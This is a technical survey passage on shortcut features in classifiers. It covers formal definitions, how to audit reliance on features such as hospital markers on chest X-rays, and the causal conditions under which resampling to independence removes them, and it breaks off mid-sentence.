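# Auditing and repairing shortcut features in deployed classifiers without labelled data

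## What a shortcut feature is and which labels may be missing

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy", or job applications into "interview" and "reject". Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect training data, meaning example inputs with the right answer for each, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match those answers. This procedure doesn't determine which property of the input the program will use. If a trivial property accompanies the right answer in the examples, a classifier can score well by relying on that property, then fail without warning on inputs where the two no longer occur together. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is hardest to find and repair when nobody has recorded which inputs have the trivial property, or when nobody knows the right answers for the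 inputs the classifier receives in use.

In an invented example, a developer pools 10,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals. The first specialises in severe chest infections, and its radiographers place a small metal marker in the corner of every film. The second is a general clinic that uses no marker. Pneumonia appears in 4,000 of the 5,000 films with a marker and 1,000 of the 5,000 without one. The *task label* is the correct answer for a film, either pneumonia or healthy. The *core feature* is the part of the input that the classifier is meant to use to predict the label, in this case clouding of the lung, which radiologists call opacity. The marker is a *shortcut feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and it may stop predicting the label once the classifier is deployed.

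The label and the marker divide the films into four *groups*, such as "healthy, marker present". (The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) also defines groups by class and spurious attribute.) A classifier that uses only the marker gets 80% of these films right. It classifies every marked pneumonia film and every unmarked healthy film correctly, and all 2,000 others incorrectly, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is zero. It would report pneumonia in every patient at a hospital that marks every film.

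### Competing definitions

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. Write $c$ for the core feature, $s$ for the suspected shortcut and $y$ for the task label. Then $s$ is a shortcut feature if

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c, s) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c) \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c, s) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c).$$

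Once the core feature is known, the shortcut still gives information about the label in training but not in deployment. Suppose some films show a faint haze that is equally common in sick and healthy lungs at both hospitals. In the training data, a hazy film has an 80% chance of coming from a patient with pneumonia if it has a marker and a 20% chance if it doesn't. At a new hospital where half the patients have pneumonia and radiographers mark films at random, the chance is 50% with or without a marker.

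Conditioning on $c$ excludes any association with the label that the core feature already explains. If radiographers at the new hospital marked exactly those films on which they saw opacity, the marker would still be correlated with pneumonia, but it would add no information beyond what the lung shows. The drawback is that when the core feature fully determines the label, the marker adds no information even in training. It then doesn't count as a shortcut under the definition, although a network may well learn it because it is easier to learn than the core feature.

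In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field has no unified formal definition, and avoid this problem by comparing two features within a given model. They take pairs of cases that differ in one feature and agree in the other. For each kind of pair, they calculate how often the model gives both members the same answer and subtract how often their true labels agree. If opacity matches the label exactly and the classifier reads only the marker, the result is −1 for pairs that differ only in the marker (different answers, same label) and +1 for pairs that differ only in opacity (same answer, different labels). The "shortcut bias" is half the gap between the two results, which here is 1, its maximum. It is a property of the model, not of the data alone, and computing it requires both task labels and a record of who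 has the marker.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts less formally, as decision rules that pass ordinary tests but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. It did very well on new pictures of the same sort but did no better than chance once the shapes swapped places. At least three rules (shape, number of white pixels, location) fit the original pictures, and no test set with the same regularities can tell them apart. Similarly, held-out films from the same two hospitals cannot reveal whether the pneumonia classifier relies on the marker.

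In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) shows that this definition does not transfer cleanly to X-rays, using the example of a COVID-19 classifier trained at four hospitals. Infection causes lung opacity, and it also influences which hospital admits the patient and so which watermark appears on the film. Both features are effects of the disease, but only the causal path to opacity still holds at a fifth hospital. The paper therefore defines a shortcut feature as one connected to the label by at least one path that, like the watermark's, is not conserved in the new setting. More films from the original hospitals cannot reveal which paths those are, so identifying them requires knowledge of how hospitals work.

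The causal definition and the changed-data definition often pick out the same features, but the first requires an auditor to defend a causal diagram, and the second requires the auditor to collect a changed dataset. The two definitions can also disagree about a feature. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) mentions chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier for collapsed lungs may learn to spot the tube. Because the treatment is common, that classifier might pass tests at many outside hospitals but would still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who have no tube yet.

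Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on which change one tries, and the literature is vague about this. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, classified 287 papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. 44% cited failure to generalise, 36% irrelevance to the task, and only 4% a causal criterion (a paper could count more than once). Few of the papers that cited generalisation specified which data a model should generalise to, and no model can generalise to all data. Relevance by itself doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that the background of a bird photograph is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird, but a core feature if the task is to recognise its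 habitat. An auditor therefore has to specify the task and where the classifier will be used before calling a feature a shortcut.

### Correlation, encoding and reliance

Steinmann and colleagues reserve "spurious correlation" for a relationship in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of it. A correlation alone does not determine which features a model will use. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), feature use depends on how well a feature predicts the label and on its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can extract it. The bias towards shortcuts was larger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and depth increased it.

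Between the data and the output lies the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a network turns each input. A model *encodes* a feature if someone can read the feature from that representation. It *relies* on the feature if its output changes because of it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, divide the matter more finely, calling the first property decodability and keeping "encoding" for any statistical information at all, readable or not. Their definition of use is interventional: a classifier $f$ uses a feature $M$ if setting $M$ to one value or another changes the distribution of its outputs,

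$$P(f \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f \mid do(M = m_2)) \quad \text{for some } m_1 \neq m_2.$$

They prove that a feature can be readable from a classifier's representation without the classifier using it. Let the representation consist of two independent numbers, $M$ and $Z$, and let the classifier output the sign of $Z$. Anyone can read $M$ perfectly from the representation, but changing it doesn't affect the output.

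In real networks too, how easily information can be read from a representation can be a poor guide to whether it affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from the parts of the representation that stand for the objects, but replacing their values with those from another image did not change the prediction. In middle layers, the same swap did change predictions, although little count information was readable there.

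The same caution applies to medical models. Networks can identify patients' race from chest X-rays, but *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which single-disease models encoded race about as strongly as a baseline network trained on ordinary photographs. This suggests that training for diagnosis added little or no reliance on race. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) compared three pretrained image models on a small glaucoma dataset, two specialised in retinal photographs and one general-purpose. The model that encoded age most weakly lost the most diagnostic accuracy when Sharma removed age and sex from its representation. Sharma adds that reliance on age need not be a shortcut, because glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, and removing one signal may remove part of the other.

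The best-known real case of a corner marker shows how easily these levels are confused. Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Hospital and label were so correlated in the data that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random sick case ranks above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing.) The images also contained information about the hospital. A network they trained to identify it was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token in the corner. Geirhos and colleagues and Bell and Wang both describe this as something the pneumonia model had learned, but the heat maps came from the hospital-identifying network and cannot show what the pneumonia model learned.

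For evidence of reliance, Zech and colleagues resampled the training films so that only the pneumonia rate at each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.739 on films from the training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia films, so its figures are rough, but the gap is large. The gap is evidence of reliance on hospital cues in general, not on the token specifically, because most regions of a film revealed which hospital it came from.

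### Three meanings of "without labelled data"

An auditor may lack *feature annotations*, which record whether the suspected shortcut feature is present in each case. In the invented example every film has a diagnosis, but perhaps nobody recorded which films show a marker. An auditor who already suspects the marker can annotate a few hundred films by hand. An auditor with no particular suspicion has to search for shortcuts. According to Steinmann and colleagues, many search methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features and that some training cases lack the shortcut. Under these assumptions, a deliberately weak network would learn the marker first and misclassify the 1,000 marked healthy films and the 1,000 unmarked pneumonia films. The auditor could then use those errors in place of the missing annotations. If every pneumonia film had a marker and no healthy film did,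 the network would make no such errors. Other methods show an expert which parts of the image drive the output, and the expert judges whether those parts are a shortcut.

Deployed cases may have no task labels, as when films arrive from a new hospital and nobody has confirmed the diagnoses. The auditor then cannot compute accuracy, overall or by group, but can still test whether the classifier relies on a feature by making a *counterfactual edit*, which adds or removes that one feature without changing the right answer. For example, painting over the corner of a film does not change the patient's diagnosis, so if the output changes, the classifier relies on what was in that corner.

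Tanaka and colleagues study a problem where such an edit is guaranteed to leave the right answer unchanged. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale while keeping the order cannot change which one does better. But it did change the predictions, and the share of variance they explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23. Tanaka and colleagues could measure this drop because they had the right answers. Without those answers, an auditor can learn that the output depends on the marker, but not how many errors follow or whether the marker still goes with pneumonia at the new hospital. That depends on a true conditional distribution, which unlabelled films alone do not reveal.

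Regulators and customers usually have no access to the training data. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor sends cases from a fixed pool to a deployed classifier one at a time, sees its decisions and perhaps its confidence scores, and tries to reach a reliable verdict in as few queries as possible. Counterfactual edits also work in this setting. Sharma proposes a check that needs only scores from the classifier. It tests whether the disease score rises with age among patients known to be free of the disease. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.30 on a glaucoma dataset whose healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, and 0.07 to 0.11 on one where age and diagnosis were largely unrelated. The check detects dependence on age but doesn't identify its source. It also requires ages and diagnoses for the audit cases, so the auditor may still need their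 own labels. Without the training data, the auditor can't measure how strongly the feature predicted the label in training.

Repair requires more than any of these audits. *Joint balancing* means resampling or reweighting the training data until the label and the shortcut feature are statistically independent. Every training case must be grouped by label and feature, so the method needs labelled cases and either feature annotations or an inferred substitute. An auditor who has the model but not its training data can collect and balance a new labelled set, then refit only the network's final classification layer, which is called *last-layer retraining*. An auditor who can only query the model can report the fault but must leave the repair to the developer.

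### The order of work

An audit starts with a proposed feature, which may come from an expert, a search through the model's errors or a look at what drives its outputs. The auditor then tests whether the model relies on that feature, preferably with an edit, because a feature that the model encodes but doesn't use may need no repair, and one that overlaps with the disease may be worth keeping. If the model does rely on a shortcut, the developer rebalances the training data and retrains the whole network or its last layer. The last step is to test the repaired model on labelled cases that played no part in the repair, group by group and if possible at an outside site, and to repeat the original edit. Overall accuracy is not enough for this check. When Sharma trained one model further on the small glaucoma dataset, its AUC hardly changed, but the correlation between score and age in healthy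 eyes nearly doubled.

Researchers developed the available tests in largely separate traditions, using different records and different access to the model. *ShortKit-ML* lists representation probing, fairness evaluation and causal inference among these traditions. The tests therefore differ in what they can show. An experiment with a planted marker can show whether a method finds a shortcut known to exist, while editing a real résumé shows whether the edit changes the output of one finished product.

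## What resampling to independence guarantees: the theory

Once a developer has jointly balanced the invented X-rays, a classifier that reads only the marker does no better than guessing. For one common kind of data, theory also guarantees that the best possible classifier on the balanced X-rays ignores the marker. For other kinds, that classifier may still use the marker, and a developer cannot tell from a table that counts labels and markers which kind of data they have.

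### The balancing formula and its cost

Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the task label and $Z$ for the suspected shortcut feature, and let $P$ be the distribution of the training data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the jointly balanced distribution as

$$Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}.$$

The fraction weights each group by the share it would have if label and feature were independent, divided by the share it actually has. Under $Q$, label and feature are independent, and the overall share of each label is unchanged. The mix of films within each group is also unchanged, because every film in a group gets the same weight.

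Suppose a developer has 10,000 films, half of them with pneumonia, and the marker agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time. There are 4,500 marked pneumonia films and 4,500 unmarked healthy ones, but only 500 unmarked pneumonia films and 500 marked healthy ones. If the marker were independent of the diagnosis, each group would have 2,500 films. The weights are 2,500/4,500 ≈ 0.556 for the common groups and 2,500/500 = 5 for the rare ones.

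| Form | What the developer does | Resulting training data |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Keeps 500 random films from each group | 2,000 different films |
| Upsampling | Includes each film from the rare groups nine times | 18,000 entries, 10,000 different films |
| Weighted resampling | Draws 10,000 films with replacement, with chances proportional to the weights | 10,000 entries, about 4,800 different films |
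| Loss weighting | Multiplies the training penalty for each film by its weight | 10,000 different films |

Unequal weights make the data less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}000 \times 0.556^2 + 1{,}000 \times 5^2} \approx 3{,}600.$$

An average over the weighted films is about as noisy as a plain average over 3,600 films, 36% of the original number. Subsampling keeps 20%. If the marker agreed with the diagnosis 99% of the time, the two figures would be 4% and 2%. At 100% the rare groups would be empty, and weighting cannot fill them. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes overlap, meaning that every combination of label and feature occurs in the training data.

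By this count, loss weighting wastes less than subsampling, but subsampling can work better in large neural networks. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making networks larger raised worst-group error under reweighting and lowered it under subsampling, even though subsampling kept only 3.4% of one dataset of celebrity photographs. This is probably because a large network can fit every training case almost perfectly, and multiplying a penalty near zero by five changes little. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a theoretical result that discarding cases can help classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible gap, because their worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the tails of the data.

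Many developers balance only the classes, which requires task labels but no feature annotations. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes class balancing as surprisingly powerful for worst-group accuracy. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that simply balancing classes and groups matched the more complex methods of the time, and that group information mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them.

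However, class balancing does not make the label and the feature independent. In the example above, it would change nothing because the classes are already equal. It can also make the feature's distribution less even. In an example using numbers from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of all films show pneumonia, and a marker appears on all of these and on a third of the healthy films. Class balancing raises the share of films with a marker from half to two thirds.

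### The case where balancing works

Makar and colleagues consider tasks in which the label causes the input image, as a disease causes opacity on an X-ray. They assume that the label and the shortcut feature are correlated but neither causes the other. They also assume that the label affects the image only through a core feature, which a classifier could in principle recover exactly from the image.

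Their goal is a *risk-invariant* classifier, one whose expected loss, or risk, is the same for every value of $P(Z \mid Y)$, the chance of a marker given the diagnosis. They hold fixed the share of sick patients, the way disease shows in the lung and the way the marker shows on the film.

The best predictor on the balanced distribution uses only the core feature, and it is also the best of all risk-invariant predictors. The proof has two steps. First, balancing makes the marker independent of the diagnosis and of the opacity, so the rest of the film adds no information about the diagnosis once the opacity is known, and the best predictor ignores it. Second, the relation between opacity and diagnosis is the same for every value of $P(Z \mid Y)$, so the risk of any predictor that uses opacity alone is also the same.

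Suppose opacity is visible on 80% of pneumonia films and 20% of healthy ones, with or without a marker, and the marker agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of pneumonia for each combination of opacity and marker.

| Film | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | 97% | 80% |
| Opacity, no marker | 31% | 80% |
| Marker, no opacity | 69% | 20% |
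| Neither | 3% | 20% |

The best classifier for the original data follows the marker whenever marker and opacity disagree. It is right 90% of the time on similar films, 50% of the time at a hospital that marks films at random, and 10% of the time where the relation is reversed. The classifier trained on balanced data is right 80% of the time at all three. Schrouff and colleagues call such a classifier optimal across the whole family of distributions, but this can only mean best among the risk-invariant ones, because a classifier that uses the marker does better on data like the original training set.

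The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the large weights make training erratic, so Makar and colleagues add a regulariser, a penalty in the training objective that grows when the network's internal representation is distributed differently for marked and unmarked films. This penalty is safe only after balancing, which makes the share of films showing opacity 50% in both groups. In the original data, 74% of marked films and 26% of unmarked films show opacity because marked patients are more often ill, so the penalty would discourage the network from using opacity itself.

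Real datasets record many attributes, and balancing on all of them would leave most groups empty. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, prove that under the same kind of causal structure it is enough to balance on the attributes that directly affect the image. In their example of eye disease in diabetics, the type of camera affects the image directly, while sugar intake affects it only through the disease and so doesn't need balancing. They find the relevant attributes by testing whether each one predicts the label when all other attributes are fixed, and whether it is still related to the image when the label and all other attributes are fixed. An attribute must pass both tests.

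The simple weights require counts for each group, which don't exist for a continuous attribute such as age. Zheng and Makar instead shuffle the labels in a copy of the data, so that label and attributes are unrelated. They then train a second classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of label and attributes from real ones, and use its predicted odds that a pair is shuffled as the weight.

### Two conditions and four causal graphs

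Schrouff and colleagues generalise the result to other causal structures. They divide the input into three parts, which a developer normally cannot observe separately. The core part $C$ has a causal link with the label but none with the shortcut feature, and the shortcut part $S$ has a link with the feature but none with the label. An entangled part $E$ has links with both. They prove that the best predictor on the balanced data is risk-invariant if two conditions hold:

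$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid C] \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \perp_Q Z \mid Y.$$

The left-hand condition, sufficiency, means that after balancing, the core part $C$ contains all the information in the input about the label, so the best predictor does not use $S$ or $E$. The right-hand condition, conditional independence, means that among patients with the same diagnosis, $C$ has the same distribution with and without the shortcut feature. The relation between $C$ and the label therefore stays stable when the feature becomes more or less common in either class. Together the conditions are enough for the guarantee, but balancing may sometimes work without them.

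The table applies them to four causal graphs, in which an arrow points from cause to effect and $U$ is an unobserved common cause.

| Graph | Sufficiency | Conditional independence | Verdict of Schrouff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input: $C \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z \rightarrow S$ | Holds | Holds | Risk-invariant and optimal |
| Input causes label: $C \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z \rightarrow S$ | Fails in general | Fails | Risk-invariant, not optimal |
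| Second hidden factor $V$, related to $Y$ and $Z$ and visible in the input | Fails | Holds | Neither |
| Entangled signal: $Y \rightarrow E \leftarrow Z$, with $C$ and $U$ as in the top row | Fails | Holds | Neither |

Makar and colleagues study the case in the top row. The common cause might be the hospital, which affects both how sick its patients are and whether its staff use markers.

The graph in which input causes label fits tasks such as predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful, because readers vote in response to the text. Suppose half of all reviews are about books and half are about clothing, and half of each kind are detailed. Readers find 90% of detailed book reviews helpful, 50% of short book reviews, 50% of detailed clothing reviews and 10% of short clothing reviews. In the training data, a meaningless tag appears on every book review and no clothing reviews.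 Half of the tagged reviews and half of the untagged reviews are detailed, so the tag is independent of detail.

Joint balancing creates a relation between the tag and the level of detail. Few reviews with the book tag are unhelpful, so each of these gets a weight of 1.67, and five in six of them are short. After balancing, 40% of the tagged reviews are detailed, compared with 60% of the untagged ones. The best predictor then gives a detailed review a 79% chance of being helpful if it has the tag and 70% if it doesn't, so the tag still affects the output. Even a classifier that uses only the level of detail changes in accuracy, from 70% on the original reviews to 74% on the balanced ones.

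Schrouff and colleagues nevertheless list this graph as risk-invariant, and in their experiment on Amazon reviews a model trained on balanced data did about equally well with and without the association, though balancing clearly reduced accuracy. The invented example shows that their conditions do not guarantee risk invariance. A developer who balances data of this kind should test whether the model still relies on the shortcut, rather than assume that it doesn't.

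With a second hidden factor, the core part may not be sufficient even after balancing on the marker. Suppose the hospital that treats the sickest patients also uses a scanner that produces darker films. Balancing makes the marker uninformative, but darkness still predicts pneumonia. In the real data from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, balancing on the metal token alone would have left all the other hospital cues in place.

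Balancing on the hospital itself covers more shortcut features. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this by equalising disease rates between hospitals before training. Balancing often improved worst-group performance but not always, contrary to earlier claims that it is enough. Part of the problem was that balancing reduced the amount of training data, since it helped more consistently in comparisons that held training set size fixed.

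### Independent overall, dependent given the input

The entangled graph is the least intuitive, because the classifier still depends on the shortcut feature even though balancing works as it should. Suppose a white patch appears at the edge of the lung if the patient has pneumonia or if the marker lies there. Half of the patients are ill, half of the films have a marker, and the two are independent. The classifier's only input is whether there is a patch.

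If there is no patch, the patient is healthy. If there is a patch, three equally likely combinations could have produced it (disease only, marker only or both), and two of them involve disease, so the best score is 2/3. Every marked film has a patch, so the average score for marked films is 2/3. Only half of the unmarked films have a patch, so their average is 1/3. Schrouff and colleagues use this arithmetic to show that a model can give higher scores to one group even when label and feature are perfectly balanced.

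Independence between $Y$ and $Z$ does not imply independence given $X$. Across all films, the marker carries no information about the diagnosis. But among films with a patch, a patient is certainly ill if there is no marker and has only a 50% chance of being ill if there is one.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, study the same problem with continuous quantities. In their example the label $y$ and the shortcut feature $z$ both enter two measurements:

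$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(ay,\,0.5), \qquad x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y - z,\,1.5), \qquad x_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(y + z,\,0.5).$$

The number $a$ sets the relation between feature and label, and balancing makes them independent, as if $a$ were zero. But the best predictor on balanced data gives $x_2$ more weight than $x_1$ because $x_2$ is less noisy, so the feature $z$ doesn't cancel out of the prediction. When $y$ has variance 1, the covariance of $x_2$ with the label is $1 + a$, which is positive in the balanced data but negative where $a = -2$. Puli and colleagues show that, under such a change, a predictor trained on balanced data can do worse than one that always predicts the base rates.

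Their remedy is to restrict what the predictor may use. For example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ equals $2y$ plus noise and does not involve $z$. They call a representation $r(X)$ uncorrelating if $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $r(X)$ in the balanced data. A predictor built on such a representation never does worse than predicting from the base rates, however the relation between $Z$ and $Y$ changes. The most informative uncorrelating representation gives the best of these predictors under every such change.

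Their training method first balances the data and then searches for this representation. It needs a value of the shortcut feature for every training case, but a human doesn't have to annotate it. For pneumonia, they used the parts of the X-ray outside the lungs as a stand-in for everything that should not affect the diagnosis.

Even when the data meet both conditions, the trained network may not meet them. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a network's final layers must be able to separate the core part from the rest. If the representation mixes them, refitting a simple last layer on balanced data can't undo the mixing. They suspect this is why last-layer retraining has worked only with networks pretrained on large datasets.

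### Balancing does not delete an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing is not, in general, equivalent to cutting the path between $U$ and the label in the causal graph and leaving everything else alone. The two are equivalent in the top row of the table, but not in the book reviews. If product type had no influence on votes, detail and tag would be unrelated. In the balanced reviews they are related, because balancing selects cases by their label, which depends on both detail and product type.

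*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives the statistical pattern that a classifier $f$ must show if editing the shortcut feature $Z$ never changes its output. The pattern depends on the causal graph. Where the label $Y$ causes the input $X$, the pattern is $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, meaning that cases with the same label have the same score distribution with and without the feature. Where the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links label and feature, it is $f(X) \perp Z$, meaning that the score distributions are equal overall. A developer can add a regulariser that penalises departures from the pattern for the relevant graph. A classifier without the pattern must change its output under some edits to the feature, but a classifier with the pattern may do so too.

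For the reviews, the right penalty is the one on overall differences in scores between tagged and untagged reviews. On the original data, a classifier that uses only the level of detail incurs no penalty, because half of the reviews in each group are detailed. On the balanced data, 40% of tagged reviews and 60% of untagged ones are detailed, so the same classifier is penalised for using the core feature. Schrouff and colleagues observed this kind of harm on Amazon reviews, where medium-strength penalties made models trained on balanced data less stable.

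The order is reversed for the X-rays, and the penalty for unequal scores overall does harm unless the developer balances the data first. Whether the two tools help or hurt therefore depends on whether the image is a cause or an effect of the label.

The penalty for unequal scores within each label class can also do harm when there is a second hidden factor. In Schrouff and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment, the penalty seems to have made the model rely entirely on that second factor, and worst-group performance fell to chance. With an entangled signal, however, the penalty markedly improved worst-group performance.

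These contrasting responses can help diagnose the problem when nobody can draw the graph. Schrouff and colleagues tried this on a classifier for blond hair, a label that applies to half of the women in the photographs and about 7% of the men. Balancing helped but left a large gap between groups. Pretraining raised accuracy without clearly making the error rates more equal, so a poor representation was unlikely to explain the gap. The regulariser then left worst-group accuracy very low, so they suspected another hidden factor, which they could not identify. The inference assumes that the label causes the image, and it requires both labels and feature annotations.

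### Whether independence is the right target

So far independence has been the goal because the marker has no real connection with pneumonia. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues for the same goal on much wider grounds, holding that in language tasks *every* correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, so a competent reader considers how the words combine and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The paper therefore defines a competency problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any single feature, so that $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ when there are two labels. A dataset that departs from this lets a model score well without understanding the text.

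They also model how such departures arise. Imagine a person who collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source but rejects a fraction $r$ of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". For every positive review with the word there remain $1 - r$ negative ones, so the share of positive reviews among those with the word is

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If the collector rejects half of them, the share is 67%. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%; it only makes the departure easier to detect. The test is a standard comparison of an observed proportion $\hat p$ with the expected $p_0$ over $n$ occurrences of the word:

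$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}.$$

A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 60% of the time to stand out at $z = 2$, while for a word that occurs 10,000 times 51% is enough. A program can check which words a text contains, so the test needs task labels but no human annotation of features. Gardner and colleagues applied it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a very large number of words predicted the label. A model trained on SNLI had learned some of these correlations. Given a single word as input, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly correlated words than for the least correlated ones.

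The argument is strong when the goal is to test whether a model understands language, but much weaker when the goal is to train a useful classifier. Gardner and colleagues themselves concede that a system meant to classify real film reviews benefits from using the fact that "amazing" is usually praise.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a miniature grammar to show that correlation is a poor guide to which features should matter. Every review in it has a subject, a verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was great". If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" is a shortcut feature because it predicts praise, although swapping it for "sushi" wouldn't change the verdict. Conversely, suppose positive reviews use "was great" and "wasn't bad" equally often, and negative ones use "was bad" and "wasn't great" equally often. No verb or adjective then predicts the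 label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the verdict.

In this grammar, the verb and the adjective are both uninformative about the label only at that exact balance. Real reviewers write "was great" far more often than "wasn't bad", and nobody would call that a bias in the data. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree, and that identifying the correlations that could harm a classifier requires knowledge of the task.

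*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) quantifies the distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it.

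They then tested how balancing affects each kind of feature, using sentence pairs like those in SNLI. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to the end of some sentences, and the necessary one was the share of words that the two sentences have in common. In both cases they balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Performance was about the same in both groups with the exclamation marks, but differed greatly with word overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label anywhere in the training data. Pairs with many shared words require different knowledge from pairs with few, and a model trained on one group doesn't gain the knowledge needed for the other just because the labels are balanced.

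Subsampling also made the exclamation marks harder to decode from the model's representation, but word overlap remained as easy to decode as before. Joshi and colleagues explain that the model keeps encoding overlap because it needs it in combination with other features. When they removed overlap from the representation, accuracy on the hardest cases dropped sharply. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a repair failed just because the feature can still be decoded after balancing.

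Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) ask in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* how far balancing would have to go. Suppose a training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good".

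Balancing word pairs as well as single words can remove everything a model could learn from. Suppose the label is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Neither bit alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs requires adding each pair again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would remove every shortcut and still leave enough to learn from. They also doubt that this would be desirable, because people rely on default assumptions whenever a text leaves something out, and a model can't learn those defaults from a balanced dataset.

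The same objection applies to X-rays whenever the suspected feature has a real link with the disease. In the example with 80% reliable opacity, suppose radiographers at a new hospital put markers on films of patients they already believe to be ill. The original classifier follows the marker, so it is right whenever the marker agrees with the diagnosis, while the balanced classifier is right 80% of the time. Balancing therefore improves accuracy at that hospital if the marker agrees in fewer than 80% of cases and reduces it if the marker agrees more often. Unlabelled films don't reveal which is true.

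## What cannot be learned when the true conditional distribution is unknown

At a hospital where the marker is correlated with disease, a balanced classifier gives the wrong probabilities. To correct them, the developer needs the true conditional distribution, which here is the share of marked films and the share of unmarked films that show pneumonia. The developer can work out those shares from unlabelled films only by making an assumption about what has stayed the same since training, and often can't confirm that assumption from the films.

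### How balancing over-corrects

Suppose a sign on the lung appears in 75% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of healthy patients, whether or not the film has a marker. Its likelihood ratio is 75/25 = 3, so seeing it triples the odds of pneumonia. In the balanced training data, half of the marked films and half of the unmarked ones show pneumonia, so the odds are 1 before the sign is seen and 3 after. The classifier therefore assigns a film with the sign a 0.75 probability of pneumonia, with or without a marker.

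At the new hospital, 70% of marked films and 30% of unmarked films show pneumonia. For a film with the sign, the correct odds are

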